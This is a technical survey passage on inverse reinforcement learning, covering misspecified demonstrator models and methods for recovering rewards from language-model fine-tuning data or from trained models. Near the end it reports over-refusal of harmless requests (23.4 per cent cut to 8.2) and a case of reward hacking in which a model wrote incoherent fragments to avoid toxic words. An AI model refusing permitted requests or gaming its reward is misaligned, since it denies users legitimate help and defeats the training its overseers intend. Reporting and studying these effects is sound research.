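*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses which environment the next demonstrations should come from. This suits a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The algorithm first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then computes how sharply the likelihood would curve in each environment as the reward changes. The curvature is zero along changes to the reward that demonstrations in that environment cannot distinguish. The algorithm requests the next demonstrations from the environment that would add the most curvature where earlier data have left the reward uncertain.

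After n rounds, the value lost in the worst of the available environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This rate is faster than the usual 1/√n because the loss grows with the square of the error in the reward. The rate does not depend on the number of available environments, although the bound on the initial cycling phase does. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain however much data is collected. In the experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards with as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations that the alternatives needed.

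These guarantees assume a reward that is linear in known features and a demonstrator who is soft-optimal with a known entropy weight. The required initial phase grows with the fourth power of the episode's length, though Villin and colleagues found that a much shorter one worked in practice. If the demonstrator does not follow the assumed model, their guarantees and those of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour include an additional error.

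### Choosing one reward from the set

When only one environment is available and no anchor is credible, the analyst can report every reward function that fits the behaviour or choose one by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* takes the first approach. It states a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward, and keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is guaranteed to shrink it if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its stated limit, on state-action pairs that the others never visited.

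Adding demonstrators in the same environment cannot remove potential shaping, because shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the shortfalls unchanged. The paper limits shaping only by requiring rewards to be non-negative and add up to one. The set also always contains the uniform reward, under which all policies are equally good, and a solver may return it unless the analyst adds a rule for choosing among the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli suggest taking the centre of the set, and the paper adopts a related idea.

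A rule of this kind gives the same answer each time and avoids useless rewards. In the wait-or-go example, though, it would select one of the infinitely many rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour. That reward would give a prediction between 0 and 100 per cent for the new environment, but the behaviour would provide no evidence that the prediction is right.

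## When the demonstrator does not choose as the model assumes

Most guarantees about the recovered reward assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, discounts the future at the rate the analyst chose, and knows what each action leads to. People rarely meet all three conditions. As with a faulty world model, the upper level then compensates by changing the reward, so the recovered reward may fit the recorded actions perfectly and still be wrong.

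### A wrong discount factor

Suppose three analysts study the wait-or-go demonstrator who goes with probability 0.8. They all set the reward for waiting to 0 but assume different discount factors. Each finds a reward for going that reproduces that probability exactly. The table shows what each would predict if the reward for going fell by half, and if the demonstrator gained a second exit worth 5.

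| Assumed γ | Fitted reward for going | Goes at half the reward | Episodes ending by the new exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.87 | 57% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 63% | 88% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 67% | 97% |

As before, a lower discount factor leads to a smaller estimated reward. When the reward is halved, the three analysts make fairly similar predictions because each halves their own estimate. The new exit has a fixed value, so the size of the estimate matters, and the analysts disagree about which exit the agent prefers.

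van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known because choices alone do not identify it without further assumptions or data. An experiment could supply such data. If the reward is a payment, the analyst could halve it and record a few hundred decisions, which would be enough to distinguish 57 per cent from 63. This works only if waiting really is worth 0 and the demonstrator is otherwise soft-optimal.

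### A demonstrator who never varies

If every recorded choice is "go", the likelihood has no maximum, so gradient ascent never converges and the fitted reward depends mainly on when the program stops. At γ = 0.9 with a step size of 1, the fitted reward is about 26 after 1,000 rounds, 47 after 10,000 and 69 after 100,000.

A short recording can cause this even if the demonstrator does not always make the same choice. Someone who goes with probability 0.8 will go ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time. Ten choices of "go" give a lower limit on the reward but no upper limit. A demonstrator who went less than 74 per cent of the time would make ten such choices in a row less than 5 per cent of the time, so the reward is probably at least 13.2.

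A prior on the reward makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends largely on the prior. With a normal prior centred on 0, the most probable reward after ten choices of "go" is 18.3 if the prior's standard deviation is 10, and 27.4 if it is 20. Villin and colleagues exclude deterministic demonstrators from their guarantees.

### The wrong amount or kind of randomness

A wrong entropy weight does little harm. If the demonstrator's entropy weight is twice what the analyst assumes, the fitted reward is half the true one, and the ranking of policies does not change. Predictions stay correct as long as the demonstrator's randomness stays the same. The scale matters only when the analyst combines the fitted reward with a known amount, such as the exit worth 5 or an anchor action with a nonzero reward.

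*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that this is the only mismatch the maximum-causal-entropy model tolerates if the recovered reward must rank all policies correctly. The paper also studies Boltzmann-rational agents, which use ordinary optimal values instead of soft ones and so do not count future entropy.

The difference can reverse the sign of the inferred reward. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator dislikes going, with a reward of −1. Waiting forever is worth 0, so it goes 27 per cent of the time. A soft-optimal agent has an extra reason to wait, because waiting lets it choose at random again, and it would go only 16 per cent of the time even at a reward of 0. The maximum-entropy fit therefore assigns going a reward of 1.82 instead of −1.

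The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates more mismatch with the demonstrator's actual behavior if the analyst needs only the best policy. Skalse and Abate show that it then works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates no mismatch.

### False beliefs and missing information

A demonstrator may act sensibly on a false belief about the environment. Suppose the reward for going is 5 and γ is 0.9, but the demonstrator believes that each wait has a 20 per cent chance of ending the episode with nothing. With this belief, the demonstrator goes 77 per cent of the time. An analyst who uses the true transition probabilities infers a reward of 14.5.

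The mistake matters once the demonstrator learns that waiting is safe. The demonstrator then goes only 44 per cent of the time, but the analyst still predicts 77 per cent. A false belief of this kind also has exactly the same effect as a lower discount factor, here 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the analyst could not tell from these recordings which one caused the behaviour.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give the example of a person who operates a robotic arm without understanding its controls. The arm moves somewhere the operator did not intend, and the learner infers the wrong goal.

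The demonstrator sometimes knows things that the recordings leave out. Suppose a light turns green or red at random before each step, and going earns 15 on green but nothing on red. A soft-optimal agent goes 94 per cent of the time on green and almost never on red, or 47 per cent of the time overall. If the recordings omit the light, the agent appears to choose almost at random, and the fitted reward for going is 5.5. If the light then stayed green permanently, the agent would go 78 per cent of the time, but the fitted reward would still predict 47 per cent.

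Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem with healthcare in mind, where a clinician may have seen something missing from the patient's record. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the clinician's actions appear optimal. If a small and medically plausible change is enough, missing information may explain the actions better than an unusual reward does.

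### Systematic human biases

Standard IRL can mistake biases for rewards in the same way. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention on a road with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. The test gave standard IRL the true collision penalties and let it add a bonus for driving over ice. Standard IRL assumes that drivers notice everything, so it can infer that a driver who overlooks the ice likes driving on it.

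Short planning horizons cause a similar error. In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who looks at most four steps ahead in a grid world sees the reward at the bottom but not the one at the top, and so heads for the bottom. A Boltzmann-rational agent would take the same path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality misjudges their relative sizes. In the paper's random decision problems and driving simulation, assuming the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. When the bias was modelled correctly, some biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than unbiased behaviour did.

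People also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human error assumes the policy stays fixed. Fitting one reward to episodes from before and after someone improves is as misleading as pooling two groups of demonstrators.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a model of limited foresight on human data. In one task, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. Kim and colleagues modified AIRL, the adversarial method from earlier sections, by training four policies on one shared reward. Each policy counted rewards directly over a different number of steps and used a learned estimate for everything later. A separate network set the mix of the four policies in each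 state.

They withheld 8 of the 40 pedestrian maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios, then measured how often the person took the action that was most likely under each model.

| Task | Standard AIRL | With state-dependent foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Highway overtaking | 62.9% | 71.8% |

Measures of inferred planning depth also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity. The shared reward was consistent with the one from standard AIRL, so the better predictions seem to come mostly from the planning model and do not show that the new reward is more accurate.

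The inferred depth is also hard to interpret. If the learned estimate of later rewards were exact, the average training signal would be the same however many steps were counted directly, so the four policies would have the same target. They differ because the estimates are imperfect, so "depth" partly reflects training error. A mixture of four policies is more flexible than a single policy, which could improve predictions even if people did not plan in this way.

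### How a small mismatch can cause a large error

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far the recovered reward can be from the true one. The distance it uses runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. A constant reward ranks all policies equally, and its distance from any reward that does not is 0.5. A method that cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 therefore offers no better guarantee than returning a constant reward.

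"Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification" proves that the maximum-causal-entropy model cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong. The argument about discounting uses a traveller who can go from A to C directly or through B. Whatever the original rewards, adding 0.9x to the reward for going from A to B and subtracting x from the reward for going from B to C leaves behaviour unchanged at γ = 0.9, because the two changes cancel. At γ = 0.89, the route through B gains 0.01x, which is 10 when x is 1,000. A large enough x can reverse the traveller's preferred route, however close the two discount factors are.

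Their example for transitions is a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might assign 1 to each of these outcomes, and another might assign −1 to moving straight right and 2 to either diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If moves became certain, the reward for moving right would be 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to every policy that depends on the reward only through the optimal Q-values.

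Small errors in the observed policy can also be serious. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.1 for going produces a rate of 17.0 per cent, and a reward of −0.1 produces one of 15.9 per cent. These rewards rank policies in opposite orders, but telling them apart takes thousands of decisions. Excluding small rewards does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can add large numbers to a reward without strengthening the underlying preference.

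These are worst-case results, and they depend on allowing a wide range of rewards. If the analyst fixes the reward for waiting at 0 and uses γ = 0.89 when the truth is 0.9, the fitted reward is 14.4 instead of 15.87, and going is still better than waiting. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may rule out their counterexamples, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction.

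Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that restrictions of this kind have already made the reward unique. They begin with a negative result of their own. For any dataset with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is very close to the assumed model but produces a large error in the reward. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, so they consider it unlikely in practice. Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action curves downward in the reward parameters by at least some amount c > 0. Then

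E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)],

where θ̃ is the fitted reward and θ\* the true one. The right-hand side averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's choices and the model's choices under the true reward. A better model of the demonstrator therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

In the wait-or-go example, suppose the true reward is 15.87 and the demonstrator discounts at 0.89, so that the go rate is 83 per cent. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers a reward of 17.5, an error of 1.6. If rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 20, the theorem permits an error of up to 5.7, more than three times the actual error. This limit grows as larger rewards are allowed, because the likelihood flattens and c approaches zero. The theorem gives no limit for a demonstrator whose choices never vary.

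Hong and colleagues also tested several simulated biases in grid worlds and Lunar Lander, and used recordings of real people playing Lunar Lander. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate object that a unique best reward is rare in practice and that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues' bound applies only when the analyst already knows enough to rule out the alternative rewards with credible restrictions, and Skalse and Abate's theorems apply otherwise.

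### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from irrationality

Learning how a person plans along with what they want still requires assumptions, because behaviour alone cannot determine both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. For every reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour, so without assumptions about the planner the data do not rule out any reward.

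The wait-or-go demonstrator may value going at 15.87 and be soft-optimal, may value going at −15.87 and systematically choose what is worse, or may want nothing and go 80 per cent of the time from habit. An assistant that accepted the first explanation would help the demonstrator go, while one that accepted the second would try to stop the demonstrator from going.

Demonstrations from several environments can often rule out potential shaping, but they don't resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward. A planner that reverses every preference, combined with the reversed reward, produces the same behaviour as the original pair in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward consistent with the behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

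Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Any such program can generate the observed policy with a short addition, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A short addition to that description also produces the "habit" account, or one in which each observed action earns 1 and the person maximises immediate reward. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so simplicity cannot separate a person's real preferences from their opposites either.

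In a less certain part of the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much longer than the empty explanations, because it has to describe many biases in detail. They support this with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of questions. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they rely on an informal idea of a reasonable language.

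They conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they fail to get it. People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, which suggests that they share such assumptions. The soft-optimal model is a very strong assumption of this kind because it fixes the whole planner and treats every systematic mistake as a preference.

### Learning the bias or assuming less about it

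An experimenter can learn the planner from tasks with known rewards. If the experimenter pays the demonstrator 5 for going and the demonstrator goes 77 per cent of the time, the soft-optimal formula implies an effective discount factor of 0.72. Suppose the same person goes 90 per cent of the time in a task with an unknown reward. The inferred reward is 8.1 with the discount factor of 0.72, compared with 22.9 with the assumed factor of 0.9. This correction requires the same bias to operate in both tasks. Learning the planner is harder without known rewards. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn general biases from several similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge.

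Bayesian methods treat the bias as another unknown and put a prior on it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that inferred preferences together with short-sighted planning and inconsistent discounting. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose beliefs are distorted by imperfect memory, and infers the unknown features of their memory from their actions as they occur. It assumes that both the person and the analyst know how the environment works, and its memory model is probably too simple for real people.

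Such a prior shows the uncertainty but may not reduce it. If the analyst knows only that γ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the wait-or-go reward could be anywhere from 3.00 to 15.87, however many episodes the dataset contains. A robust method would look for a decision that is acceptable for every reward in that range.

For their method of choosing environments, Villin and colleagues prove that the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour, apart from sampling error, if the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a slightly wrong reward. The result requires the same wrong reward to explain the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. A demonstrator with a false belief or a wrong discount factor usually fails this condition, because the reward that explains their behaviour changes with the environment.

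The feasible-set method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, described in the previous section, replaces the model of choice with a limit on how much expected reward each demonstrator loses. In the wait-or-go example, leaving aside the paper's rescaling of rewards, a limit of 1 allows the reward for going to be anywhere from −1 to 41. The range is wide because the method assumes so little. A limit of 0.3 narrows it to between −0.3 and 12.3, but wrongly excludes 15.87, because a demonstrator with that reward loses 0.39 by sometimes waiting.

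Several imperfect demonstrators can together narrow the range. The paper proves that if a weighted average of their occupancies is close to the occupancy of an optimal policy, and their limits are small, that policy is nearly optimal under every reward in the set. A second theorem covers demonstrators who are all far from optimal but whose mistakes differ enough to rule out the wrong rewards. The paper also constructs datasets where the first guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight while the maximum-entropy estimate's error stays fixed.

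Its experiment used a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts. Demonstrators did not know about some shortcuts, so their mistakes came from false beliefs about the environment. For each learned reward, the table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy when both are scored by that reward, averaged over 20 maps. Zero would mean the truly optimal policy is also optimal under the learned reward.

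| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One, who knows one shortcut (first test) | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Twenty, who know from 1 to 20 shortcuts | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One, who knows one shortcut (second test) | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, who each know a different shortcut | 0.043 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knows a different shortcut, 19 out of 20 ignore any given one. Maximum likelihood treats this as evidence against taking that shortcut, so adding demonstrators hardly helps. The feasible-set method can combine what different demonstrators know because it does not require one model to explain how often they all take each action.

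The comparison gave every demonstrator the same fixed entropy weight, so the maximum-entropy method could not estimate differences in their competence. The feasible-set method also benefited from a limit on each demonstrator's loss and a rule that chose the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and a poor baseline policy. When the limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data.

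### Checks for each fault

A high likelihood does not rule out any of these faults, so most useful checks rely on a change in the demonstrator's circumstances or on information that the fit did not use. No behavioural check can exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner, because it would pass every test that the original pair passes.

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong discount factor | Refit with several values of γ and compare their predictions for the intended use. Then change a payment by a known amount and see which prediction is right. |
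| Too little variation | Count how often each action occurs in each state. During fitting, look for rewards that keep growing while the likelihood barely improves. |
| Wrong choice rule | Add a deadline. Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents with the same reward choose alike at the last step but differently before it. |
| False beliefs | Ask demonstrators what they expect each action to do, or tell them the true odds and see whether their choices change. |
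| Missing information | Test whether variables outside the model, such as the time of day or a clinician's notes, help to predict the actions. |
| Limited attention or foresight | Make hazards easier to see or give people more time. A real preference should not disappear. |
| Learning during the recordings | Fit early and late episodes separately and compare the rewards. |

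## The same two-level fit applied to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one and appends it. This is a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is known and deterministic because it only appends the chosen token to the state. An episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

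Developers usually train a model on demonstrated answers by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of behaviour cloning that raises the probability of each token in those answers. To get a reward, they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward to those choices and train the model to increase it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives reasons to learn rewards from demonstrations instead: pairwise choices are noisy and expensive to collect, and only a few tasks have answers that a program can check.

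### A reference model in place of entropy

Language-model training usually replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference model, π_ref, which is often the model before the current stage of training. For a prompt x and a complete answer y, the lower level maximises

E[r(x, y; θ)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference chose every token with equal probability, this would be the entropy bonus again, apart from a fixed cost per token.

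Because each token has a certain outcome, the exponential formula for whole paths is exact, and the analyst can treat a complete answer as a single action:

π_θ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y; θ)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. It is finite for any bounded reward, so the analyst does not have to choose a discount factor.

The analyst has to choose a reference model, and the fitted reward depends on that choice. Suppose that, in the wait-or-go example, going means ending the answer and waiting means adding another word, with β = 1 and no discounting. If the demonstrators end with probability 0.8 at each step and the reference model with probability 0.5, the fitted reward for each extra word is −0.92. If the reference model instead ended with probability 0.9, the same demonstrations would give +0.69, and the demonstrators would appear to prefer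 long answers rather than dislike them. The demonstrations don't determine the reward for ending in either case, because every answer ends exactly once.

### The two-level problem and its gradient

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, carried ML-IRL over to language models. The team included Zeng and Garcia, who had developed the original method. Their problem is

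maximise ℓ(θ) = E[log π_θ(y | x)] over θ, averaged over the demonstrated answers,

subject to π_θ maximising E[r(x, y; θ)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two-level problems of this kind may need a rule for choosing among several optimal policies. The penalty removes that need, because only one policy is optimal for each reward. The gradient has the same form as in the general case:

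∇ℓ(θ) = (1/β) { E[∇r(x, y; θ)] − E[∇r(x, ỹ; θ)] }.

Here y is a demonstrated answer and ỹ is an answer that π_θ generates for the same prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as a contest in which the reward learns to distinguish demonstrated answers from generated ones, while the policy learns to generate answers that resemble the demonstrations.

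The same overview repeats the standard argument against cloning, that its errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. But cloning already solves the two-level problem when the reward is unrestricted, so the two-level fit differs from SFT only when the reward is restricted. Li, Li and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 1/3, and every demonstration uses the last one. SFT gives that answer a probability of 1. If the reward must lie between 0 and 2β, the two-level fit gives it 0.79 and each of the others 0.11. If the upper limit is raised to 10β, its probability exceeds 0.999.

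### Learning a reward from fine-tuning data

Li, Li and colleagues proposed two algorithms. Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT) trains a separate reward network. In each of T rounds it samples answers from the current model, makes K reward updates and then retrains the model. The implicit version, IRFT, needs no reward network, because the formula for π_θ can be solved for the reward: r equals β log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the gradient gives

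E[∇ log π_θ(y | x)] − E[∇ log π_θ(ỹ | x)].

The second average is always zero, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one whatever θ is. This leaves only the SFT gradient. In practice, IRFT differs from SFT because it passes each difference through a logistic loss and reuses answers from an earlier version of the model. The second term then no longer averages to zero, and training pushes the model away from its own earlier answers. With a single round, IRFT is the same as SPIN, an existing method that trains a model to favour demonstrated answers over its own.

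Li, Li and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared gradient in a run is at most of order 1/√(TK) + 1/T, where T is the number of rounds and K is the number of reward updates per round. They tested RFT with T = 1, which keeps the 1/T term at 1, so adding reward updates cannot bring the bound close to zero.

IRFT raised the average score over six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03 for a seven-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. SPIN reached 61.02 with the same amount of training, so IRFT's more frequent sampling of new answers added almost nothing. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average rose from 37.27 to 37.69 at best, while further SFT left it at 37.27.

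### Rewards for single tokens

Two later papers start from IQ-Learn. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast it as SFT with an added penalty that ties together the values of successive tokens. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from the case without a penalty, where IQ-Learn is simply cloning, and use the fine-tuned model as a source of rewards. Each token earns

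log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s),

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. Log-probabilities are never positive, so using the first term alone would favour short answers. Training on the difference pushes the model further in the direction that the second half of SFT had already moved it.

The experiments used 100,000 demonstrations and four base models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against plain SFT on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and ties counted as half a win.

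| Base model | SPIN | Same reward, paid at the end | Reward paid per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.0 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.7 | 58.0 | 58.9 |

Without the halfway copy, Llama's score fell to 46.4, below plain SFT.

The demonstrations do not determine the reward for each token. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given piece of text, so potential shaping can move reward freely from one token to another. Only the total for each complete answer is fixed, up to a constant for each prompt. Assigning the reward token by token can still make training less noisy, which probably explains the gains in the last column. In one example, the method gave a low reward to the digit where the researchers had inserted an arithmetic error, so this division of the total can be informative even though the data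 do not single it out.

### A reward built from eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, heavily restrict the reward by basing it on eight features of each answer, including its length, its topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. In their method, PARED, a logistic classifier learns to distinguish demonstrated answers from the language model's own. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer was demonstrated. Using a classifier this way makes PARED closer to GAIL than to maximum likelihood.

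With 4,000 demonstrations and a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, SFT won 79.0 per cent of decided comparisons against the original model, and SFT followed by PARED won 85.8 per cent. The result depended on refitting the classifier during training. With a frozen classifier, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the demonstrations, and the win rate was 58.1 per cent. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens. A frozen reward lacks the second half of the gradient, which depends on the model's current answers, so the reward for length doesn't fall when answers become too long. When the team removed length from the features, freezing made little difference.

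Whether imitation caused the improvement is less clear. In the runs that started from SFT, the features of the model's answers moved further from those of the demonstrations. A Gemma model trained directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores won 75.9 per cent of comparisons, against 61.8 per cent for one trained with PARED. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that their single judge, also a language model, may favour certain styles. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not from people.

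### Reconstructing the reward of a trained model

An analyst can also use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward used to train a finished model, treating that model as the demonstrator. The analyst samples answers from the model before training, π₀, and after it, π_E. If training reached the optimum of the penalised problem, the reward is β log(π_E/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, so the analyst doesn't need to solve a policy-optimisation problem.

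Suppose the analyst mixes up one answer from each model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that answer a came from the trained model and b from the original is

1 / (1 + exp(−[R(a) − R(b)]/β)).

A classifier that learns to recognise the trained model's answers therefore learns the reward. The formula is also the standard model of human choices between two answers, so RLHF software can fit it.

Language models suit IRL unusually well because there is one demonstrator, its answers are independent draws, and its training aimed at the kind of policy that the IRL model assumes. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a version of IRL that picks the trained model's answer out of five. They trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models in turn, and the recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. A judge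 chose the new model's answer over the original's in 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

Training directly on the same pairs without an explicit reward did slightly better, at 49.6 per cent against an average of 48.1. But people can inspect and edit an explicit reward. Beigi and colleagues split their reward into features and penalised those linked to known faults, which cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. The method needed labelled examples of each fault, so it would not find a fault that nobody had thought of.

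Earlier work used smaller models and less demanding tests. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) studied two Pythia models trained to avoid toxic language. The margin-based rewards they recovered classified sentences as toxic or not with 84 per cent accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89 per cent for the 410-million-parameter model. After training on its recovered reward, the smaller model gave toxic output for 6.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 6.7 per cent after training on the true reward and 12.4 per cent before either kind of training. The corresponding figures for the larger model were 22.3, 22.2 and 23.7 per cent. Training on the true reward had barely changed the larger model, so matching its effect is weak evidence of a good reconstruction. Eight versions of the reward from one fit classified sentences about equally well but gave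 the same sentences quite different scores.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards and narrowing it over five rounds of data. Training a model on the average reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by writing incoherent fragments. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. On a helpfulness task, the recovered reward scored the trained model's answer higher in about 73 per cent of pairs, and using an eight-billion-parameter model instead of a one-billion-parameter one hardly improved this. The method assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the chosen features. The distribution narrows with more data even when this assumption is false, so a narrow distribution does not guarantee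 a correct reward.

### Learning from misclassified pairs

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, argue that the most informative pairs of outputs are those that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their failure-aware IRL adds a second component to the reward and trains it only on these "failures", with a stricter loss. One version identifies failures by the gap between the two scores, and the other uses toxicity labels. The share of pairs that the first version treats as failures falls from 20 per cent to zero during training.

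The table shows results for Pythia-410M with 20,000 pairs. F1 measures classification accuracy, and AUC is the probability that the reward ranks a random good example above a random bad one. STARC measures the distance from the true reward after removing differences of scale and level. It is 0 for identical rewards and 2 for opposite ones.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
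| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware margin, using labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware entropy, using labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware margin, using score gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware entropy, using score gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

In Patel and colleagues' own figures, the version without labels classifies best but is the furthest from the true reward, although they write that it comes closest. A likely reason for the distortion is that this version forces a clear gap between answers that are about equally toxic. Only the version with labels brings the reward closer to the true one, but an analyst who has such labels already knows much of what the reconstruction is supposed to reveal.

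The recovered reward was still useful for retraining. A model with 360 million parameters retrained with the failure-aware reward produced toxic text 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the standard IRL reward and 4 per cent for the true reward.

Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter margins for failures shrink the set of admissible rewards. But for the linear rewards in their theorem, any admissible reward meets the stricter margins once it is multiplied by a large enough constant. The stricter margins therefore exclude only scaled-down copies of rewards that stay in the set, so every ranking of answers that was possible before remains possible.

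### Which difficulties remain

Known transitions remove several problems described in earlier sections. The analyst doesn't need a world model, and the language model can generate as many answers as the fit requires. The vocabulary is finite, so the program can compute the probability of every next token exactly. Potential shaping also does less harm than in robotics, because the transitions never change and appending a token works the same way for every model.

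There are still far too many states to list in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. No program can sum over them all to compute Z(x), so training has to estimate the lower level from samples. Convergence bounds that grow with the number of states are of no practical use. The data also provide little information about answers that neither the demonstrator nor the comparison model ever writes. The reward for those answers depends on how the network generalises, and a model trained to maximise the reward may well move towards them.

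Fine-tuning data usually come from many authors, and a single reward can misrepresent all of them, as it did for the slow and fast groups in the wait-or-go example. Wiliński and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting one reward to answers written for adults and another to answers written for children. The initial weight on length was 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children. Most datasets do not record who wrote an answer or for whom, so the analyst would have to infer the groups.

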